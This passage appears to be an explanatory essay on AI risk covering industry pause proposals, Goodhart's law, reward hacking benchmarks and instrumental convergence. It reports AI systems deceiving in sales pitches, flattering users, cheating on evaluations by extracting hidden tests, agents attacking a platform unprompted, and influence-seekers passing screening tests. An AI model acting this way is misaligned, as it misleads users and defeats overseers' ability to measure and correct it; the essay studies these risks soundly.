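El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across both training methods and all the measures, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which its product description didn't mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The gains in persuasion extended from simulated customers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

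The increases look larger in relative terms. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 per cent, but from a low starting point. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation, although the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent.

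Winning did not always go together with deception. Qwen made more false claims about products but won hardly any more sales, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding a model for winning can make it less truthful, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in a company that also tested for honesty and faced lawsuits over false advertising.

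### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to accept a serious competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

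On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says the new policy replaces a binary trigger with a more flexible set of responses. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

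Competition clearly helped to weaken Anthropic's promise to pause, since the company gave it as a reason. But that doesn't prove that pausing alone would have made the world less safe. A company that found its promise too expensive could have made the same argument. The argument is also weaker if the next company in line is equally careful, because the leader's pause would then do little harm to safety.

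Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. A company has less reason to agree to slow down in return for a rival's promise if it expects the rival to break that promise once keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

### Proposals to slow down together

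In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted companies to have a way to slow down together, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

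Employees of frontier AI labs wrote in an open letter that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They were worried partly about something close to an intelligence explosion, but this pressure applies however fast AI advances.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the comparison is right, an agreement will need penalties for companies that break it. But some companies may sincerely prefer to slow down if everyone else does, and they would need only a reliable way to check on one another. The statement doesn't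 show which situation the companies are in, because a company that planned to defect would also have a reason to support it.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways to organise a joint slowdown: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose tests can trigger a pause for everyone, and a legal requirement. In September 2026, an appeal from the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the leading companies to negotiate a framework at once and let third parties verify it, arguing that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

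Amodei set out his own plan that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

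1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that outsiders can check whether they keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

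Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a released product, but it would do little about accidents inside a laboratory or the race to build the next model.

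If the race model is right, the plan's evaluators could encourage the runner-up to cut precautions by revealing how far ahead each company is. To avoid this, they would need to confirm that companies follow their safety procedures without passing on details of what the companies' models can do. But Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

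Some critics objected to who was making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that unregulated companies racing for customers and investors were likely to produce the worst outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, replied to similar suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere. Both can be right, because a company can sincerely propose rules that also benefit it.

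### Rivalry between states

Governments face the same problem with higher stakes. American companies and officials fear that slowing down would let China take the lead, and China has little reason to trust a proposal to slow down from a country that restricts its access to chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

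Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In the race model, these goals partly conflict. Restrictions may increase America's lead, Δ, which would let American companies be more careful, but they may also increase hostility, e. Since the leader's safety level is Δ/e, a policy that doubles both leaves safety unchanged. Better verification would help regardless of the lead, because each government could then slow down without relying on the other's word.

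### What happened after September

By the end of November, Anthropic had taken some burdensome steps alone. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers had been working inside the company since mid-October with access similar to employees'. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable.

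These steps disprove the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone, but they fit the race model fairly well. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) includes Amodei's remark that the six-week delay was "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a lead of a few months can spend six weeks on safety and stay ahead, but it can't spend a year.

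The gap between what Anthropic does and what it wants the law to require also suggests that competition limits its caution. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. A company would be more willing to accept a longer delay if its rivals had to wait too. But the difference may have a more ordinary explanation, such as Anthropic wanting to try a short wait first.

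Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to slow the development of advanced models but kept releasing new ones, explaining that they intended to slow down, not stop. The continued releases show that any slowdown was modest, but they don't prove that the promises were empty, because we don't know how many models the two companies would have released without those steps.

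### Whether safety can pay

Competition can reward safety as well as punish it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to explain this to the companies they had turned down, which then usually became much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

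To include this effect in the race model, suppose that a better reputation offsets a share b of the reduction in a team's score from taking precautions, so that the score is c − (1 − b)s. The leader's safety level then becomes Δ/(e(1 − b)). In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, offsetting half the reduction would double the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. If reputation offset all of it (b = 1), safety and speed would no longer conflict.

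The best evidence for a race to the top is that Anthropic acted first on admitting evaluators and OpenAI, its main rival, soon promised to do the same. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection, that Anthropic's position at the front encourages others to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its precautions. He argues that this does more harm than good if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

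Customers don't always reward restraint, and the most powerful ones can punish it. When Anthropic refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist military pressure. The employees favoured restraint, as Amodei's theory predicts, but the Pentagon wanted the opposite and had other suppliers.

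Investors seem to have tolerated a short delay in training. Anthropic's shares rose by 5 per cent on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading soon after a company's stock market debut is weak evidence, however, and shareholders might react differently if a delay caused Anthropic to lose its lead.

Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that victims can trace to them and courts can value in money. For example, El and Zou suggest that the invented claim about the silicone case could violate American consumer protection law. But liability gives less protection against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and no one would be left to compensate after human extinction. Amodei opposes weakening existing liability but thinks liability is not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

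Regulation can prevent the runner-up from winning by taking extreme risks, which reputation and lawsuits cannot do. In the earlier example, suppose the law requires every team to have a safety level of at least 0.5. The runner-up can't go any lower, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.7 and still win. Without the law, it could go no higher than 0.4. The leader ends up more careful than the law requires because the runner-up can no longer make up for being behind by being reckless.

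A minimum safety standard works only if the regulator can measure safety and apply the standard to everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained in Freedom Bunker that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against bad regulators and that companies with many lawyers would write rules to exclude smaller competitors. Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A national standard also can't bind foreign developers, so a government that fears losing to another country may refuse to set it high enough.

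## Optimising for what can be measured

Sales, votes and clicks are easy to count, which makes them convenient targets for training an AI system. They are proxies, or stand-ins, for goals that are hard to measure. A shop may want satisfied customers, for example, but it can record a sale long before it finds out whether the buyer regrets it.

Proxies are useful because they usually rise and fall with the goal. For example, pupils who have learned more tend to get better exam results. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that such a relationship tends to break down once people turn the measure into a target. If a government judges schools on exam results, a school may drop music to make time for exam subjects, or it may help its pupils cheat. Dropping music raises results by neglecting something the exams don't measure, while cheating raises them without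 any learning. AI systems can also neglect what a measure leaves out or cheat on the measure itself, and researchers call the cheating reward hacking.

In an early example from Krakovna's list, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, but it built a radio instead. A genetic algorithm generates many designs, keeps those that score best and makes altered copies of them. The radio passed the test because it produced the required signal, but it did so by picking up signals from nearby computers and would presumably have failed if someone had moved the computers.

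### What an objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that if an objective omits variables that people care about, an optimiser is likely to push those variables to extreme values. It doesn't need to be hostile to do this. An omitted variable has no weight in the objective, so even a tiny improvement in the score justifies any sacrifice of it.

Suppose a region has 10 units of water to divide between irrigation, x, and drinking, y. Its people's welfare is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit in either use helps less than the last, and a severe shortage in either is disastrous. An AI system allocates the water and is scored on the harvest, which depends only on x.

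| Irrigation (x) | Drinking water (y) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

As x rises from 2 to 5, the harvest and people's welfare improve together, and anyone who checked at each step would conclude that the harvest was an excellent measure of welfare. Beyond 5, welfare falls, and by x = 8 the whole gain is gone, although irrigation water has quadrupled. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 increases irrigation by less than 1 per cent but reduces welfare by more than the region ever gained.

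Early success therefore does not show that a proxy is safe. The harvest figures never include drinking water, so the data from the good years contain no sign of where the reversal will come. A weak optimiser that stopped at x = 5 would serve the region better than a strong one that reached 9.99, so making the system more capable can make the outcome worse even if its objective stays the same.

### When the reversal is certain

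Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that the same reversal happens under fairly general conditions. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises whenever any attribute increases.
- Resources limit which combinations are possible. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- The AI system's objective covers fewer than L attributes, rises with each attribute it covers and never changes.
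- The system keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.
- For any level of utility u, the possible states that are at least as good as u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.

However low a level of utility we choose, optimisation will eventually bring people down to that level or below it if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it omits some, and whatever method of optimisation is used. The region with 10 units of water is an example if we measure the two uses by their logarithms.

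Part of the proof makes Russell's argument precise. Suppose the system settles on a state in which an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The system could then raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that counts towards the score, so it would not have settled. Therefore, if the system settles anywhere, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum.

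Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in its objective. Revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

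The theorem does not show how soon the loss comes, and a company might replace its system long before then. The size of the loss also depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If a law reserved 3 units of water for drinking, the system would stop at x = 7 and welfare would be 3.04, still better than at the start. Such rules can limit the damage, but only to things that someone thought to protect.

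### Christiano's slow catastrophe

Paul Christiano described how this problem could affect a whole society in Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from a difference between goals that people can pursue by trial and error and goals that they can't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. To help Bob find out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, the campaigner has to understand what would make that true, and no quick test will show whether the help succeeded. Christiano gives several such pairs:

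| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading people | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making them feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge |
| Improving the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live good lives |
| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

The goals on the left are already easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can test huge numbers of strategies against any goal that can be scored quickly, while progress on the goals on the right still depends on human understanding. AI may help with both, but their relative speed matters because both kinds of effort influence the same decisions. If persuasion improves faster than people's ability to judge arguments, Bob's vote will depend more on the campaign and less on what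 he wants.

In Christiano's story, companies pursue profit, at first mostly by serving customers and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them and make people feel safer by hiding their own failures. Legislation appears to help voters, while they become less able to see what is happening.

For a while, people notice the problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, finding a good correction becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people automate that job as well. The automated overseer also learns by trial and error and needs an easily measured objective. Large reforms eventually meet resistance from the many systems whose scores they would lower. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something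 has gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for some time.

None of these problems requires an intelligence explosion. Christiano thinks rapid progress would make them worse, but his scenario depends on fairly broad use of AI throughout society, which he thinks is less likely if progress is faster. He expects a second danger to arise under these conditions, from systems that seek influence for themselves, but the outcome described in Part I would be a serious loss even without it.

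The weakest step in Christiano's argument is the claim that people won't be able to build better measures. AI could make hard goals easier to measure. For example, a model could read a million conversations and judge whether the advice in them was good, which no survey could do. But if the model is trained on people's approval, it may rate persuasive advice above good advice. Christiano gives a plausible mechanism but no evidence that better measures will always fail. He also accepts that people could reasonably disagree about whether the purposes of AI systems would be worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

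### One objective, millions of decisions

Institutions have always had bad targets, but people apply them unevenly. If a sales manager tells staff to push an unsuitable product, some will refuse, others will forget and a few will complain to a journalist. An AI model applies the same objective in every conversation, and its copies tend to make the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week with a single default personality. If a change to that personality led one user in 100,000 to make a harmful decision in a given week, it would harm 5,000 people, and their conversations might all look normal.

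This happened on a small scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, receives a rating for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that get high ratings. The update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main rating that had limited sycophancy.

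OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh good results against a vague human impression, and it went with the results. It later called this the wrong decision.

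The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode is evidence for both sides. A measure of approval stopped matching users' interests while the automated tests and the user trial still gave good results, but a central operator reversed the mistake for everyone within days, which no government could do with a million badly trained officials. The reversal was easy partly because the flattery was obvious, and a model that flattered people more subtly might have kept its good ratings for years.

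### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking has also started to interfere with measurements of what AI can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to find the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in terms of how long it would take a skilled human, that the model can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. It defined cheating as trying to improve the result by exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

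METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Companies and governments use such measurements to decide which precautions a model needs, so cheating can damage the information people would use to correct a bad objective. In this case, METR relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

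Other researchers have measured how often models cheat when they get the chance. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave models tasks, such as searching a log file, that they could complete either honestly or by taking shortcuts. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked AI agents to write programs that make predictions from data, and planted a shortcut that worked on a public test but failed on new data. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) used programming tasks in which a faulty test made honest success impossible. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* gives results that the security company Gray Swan published on 1 December 2026.

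| Measurement | Lowest rate of cheating | Highest rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Prasad and colleagues | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* | 0% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) | 86% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| CheatBench, reported by IT Brew | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan, reported by Albeu | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

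These figures don't give a single rate of cheating for AI in general, because even one model's rate varies between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of its 120 attempts at the impossible tasks, in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's tests and 11 per cent of the time on CheatBench. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, warns against pooling rates from different tests, since the rates depend on how easily a model can inspect the scoring code and on what the researchers count as an exploit. But the figures show that some widely used models cheat often and that others, on the same tests, rarely do.

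The agents' behaviour in BAITBENCH is the easiest to explain innocently. In one task, they had to predict a value for records from many sources, such as users or devices. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of finding a pattern that would also work for new sources. Half the time, the prompt told agents only to get the best public score, so an agent that used the lookup arguably did what it was told. But when Prasad and colleagues added a rule against such shortcuts, the average rate fell only from 60.2 to 54 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the problem, which fits GPT-5.4's result better than the average.

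Asking a model how it would behave is not a reliable check either. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas but then cheated in 103 of 120 impossible tasks. It clearly explained the conflict between the test and the instructions in only 19 of those 103. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the GPT-Sol model it tested reached its answers without doing the work in 49 of 97 tasks, and a manual check confirmed all 49.

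More capable models sometimes cheat more and sometimes less. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that they generally cheated more, with GPT-5 cheating on 54 per cent of one set of impossible tasks, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), the share of tasks on a programming benchmark with at least one violation rose from 1.9 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 68.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 24.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5. It then dropped sharply with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Access to the internet and to earlier versions of the code differed between models, so some of the changes may reflect differences in opportunity to cheat.

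How a model is trained probably matters more to whether it cheats than its capability alone. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on examples cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases, and the one trained by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9 per cent. Goodhart's law would predict this difference, because reinforcement learning optimises a score directly. But the models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

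### Revising the measures

People have long relied on imperfect measures. Governments manage economies with statistics that omit unpaid work, and hospitals have had targets that staff learned to game. The results are often bad but rarely catastrophic, because people notice the distortion and change the measure. Perhaps they will do the same with AI.

There is good evidence that revising a task can reduce cheating. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to search a large log for certain entries, but it found a file containing the answers and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight. When Thaman removed access to the file, o3 solved the task honestly. Simple changes of this kind reduced cheating by 87.7 per cent across the benchmark without reducing the models' success at the tasks. The low cheating rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models also suggest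 that developers can reduce cheating when they try.

Theory also partly supports the objection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can keep gaining from a system with an incomplete objective if they regularly update the objective to cover whatever they currently value most relative to the resources it takes. This is guaranteed only if the system wastes no resources and doesn't interfere with the updates, and the world changes little between them. Suppose irrigation in the earlier example rises by 0.5 units a month. If people review the system after six months, the region is at its best point and they can stop the increase there. If they first review it after a year, the whole gain is gone, and after 16 months no drinking water is left.

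The guarantee also assumes that people can see every attribute, including those the objective omits. This is the hardest condition to meet, because people often omit an attribute precisely because they can't measure it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in software. AI agents had to build 30 programs, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system. They could see tests for each feature, but a second, hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores never exceeded 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on programs over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

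An agent that tried honestly but failed to make the features work together would also produce a gap, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking. In either case, someone relying on the visible tests would see perfect results from a program that fails. The problem gets worse as programs become too long for a person to read, which is also when developers most want to rely on automatic tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but giving agents more attempts did not reliably close them.

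Correction becomes even harder if systems learn to hide what they do. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent could mean either that its training worked or that Gray Swan's tests missed something. Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading, either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

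Revising a proxy also depends on somebody wanting to change it. Customers who pay for working software will complain when it fails, so developers have a commercial reason to stop their models cheating at programming. That reason is weaker for flattery, because the users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o liked it. When a proxy fails in a way that pleases customers, voters or shareholders, the people best placed to correct it may be the least willing to do so.

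## AI systems that seek influence or control

Influence-seeking is behaviour that tends to preserve or enlarge an AI system's own power over events. A system that gathers money, computers or official authority can use them to stop people from correcting it, so it can do far more harm than a system that cheats on a programming test. It might pursue money and computers for the sake of an ordinary goal, since they help with almost any task, without hating people or wanting to rule them.

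Influence-seeking by AI systems would end in catastrophe only if the systems pursued power over people and were able to win it. It is harder to argue that either would happen if there is no intelligence explosion.

### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. The robot can't win games while it is off, and more computers would let it search more moves. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), an abstract on Omohundro's website, adds that almost all such systems would improve themselves and protect their goals from modification. These are early arguments for the instrumental convergence thesis.

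Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a formal model of part of the thesis, summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). In the model, an agent operates in a universe of separate regions. Its goals concern the states of only some regions, but it can extract resources from any of them. In nearly every case, a highly capable agent takes resources from the regions outside its goals, as long as extraction yields more than it uses.

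Suppose that the materials in an inhabited region are worth 10 units to the agent, and extracting them would use resources worth 3. The agent gains 7 by taking the materials. It leaves the people there alone only if its goals give some value to the state of their region, or if they can defend themselves well enough that extraction would use resources worth more than 10. The danger from an indifferent agent therefore depends on how much stronger it is than the people in its way.

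### Having power and pursuing it

Power can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many aims but takes more time than most people think the money is worth. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to accumulate resources first, because doing so would delay the milk.

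Gallow then considers a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices those desires make more likely. Gallow finds no bias towards most of the supposedly convergent goals, so we shouldn't give better than even odds that the agent will choose survival, self-improvement, new technology or more resources. Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later.

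To see where the bias towards later choices comes from, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and a second lets the agent pick from three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent takes the second door 75 per cent of the time. But Gallow warns that a bias towards having more choices is not a general bias towards survival or power, although they may coincide in a particular decision. Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

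In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis that they will. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes and proves that, on several precise definitions, agents with random goals tend to favour it. However, we often can't tell which of two positions gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is content with the other nine would prefer the first position. An agent that cares about only one outcome would prefer the second, because it would rather have a 25 per cent chance of that outcome than the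 11 per cent it would get by ruling out another.

An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so it would have nothing to gain from being in any other position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use for predicting the behaviour of agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope to control everything and trying to gain power is risky. The thesis therefore supports the classic story of one dominant AI better than it supports fears about many AI systems of similar ability, a situation that is more likely without an intelligence explosion.

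How much power a system would pursue also matters. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Other values, such as fairness and the welfare of others, limit what people will do for power. To predict a catastrophe, an argument must show that AI systems would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity, not just that they would seek some. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

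These are strong objections to the claim that almost any advanced AI would try to take over, but they offer less reassurance, because developers shape an AI system's goals through training rather than choosing them at random. Training could make power-seeking either more or less common than it is in Gallow's random draw.

### Knowing human values and adopting them

Thorstad discusses an example from Stuart Russell in which a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more medical trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, the model refused, responding that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

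GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that modern AI won't cause a disaster through such a crude misunderstanding, but weaker evidence about how a model would act. A system that shares human values would give this answer, but so would one that only knows which answer people want. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected cheating in written dilemmas but cheated on actual tasks.

Thorstad makes a similar point about goals that generalise badly. One simple agent learned to open chests with keys, but when there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A language model could explain why this is a mistake. Broad training probably does make such errors rarer, but a model that can explain a mistake may still make it.

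### Why training may favour influence-seeking

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano explains how training could produce systems that seek influence even though no developer wants them. Training tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that perform well. If a system seeks influence and understands its situation, it will perform well in training because developers trust and deploy systems that perform well. It may score as well as a system that aims only to do the task.

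Christiano doesn't know how often influence-seeking would appear. He worries that a wide variety of goals could lead to it, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if its understanding of the goal were still imperfect then, a little more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding. Christiano thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

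Tests meant to screen out influence-seeking systems can instead increase their share, because these systems have a particular reason to pass. Suppose developers start with 900 well-meaning systems and 100 influence-seekers, and keep only those that pass each round of testing. Only 90 per cent of the well-meaning systems pass each round, because they sometimes make honest mistakes. The influence-seekers study what the testers want, and 99 per cent of them pass. After ten rounds, about 314 well-meaning systems and 90 influence-seekers remain, so the influence-seekers' share has risen from 10 to 22 per cent.

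If only 80 per cent of influence-seekers passed the test in each round, their share would fall instead. The outcome depends on whether testers can detect influence-seeking better than the systems can hide it. Christiano expects people to need AI to help with testing once AI systems are more sophisticated than humans, but the testing AI could also learn to seek influence.

### Experiments on misaligned agents

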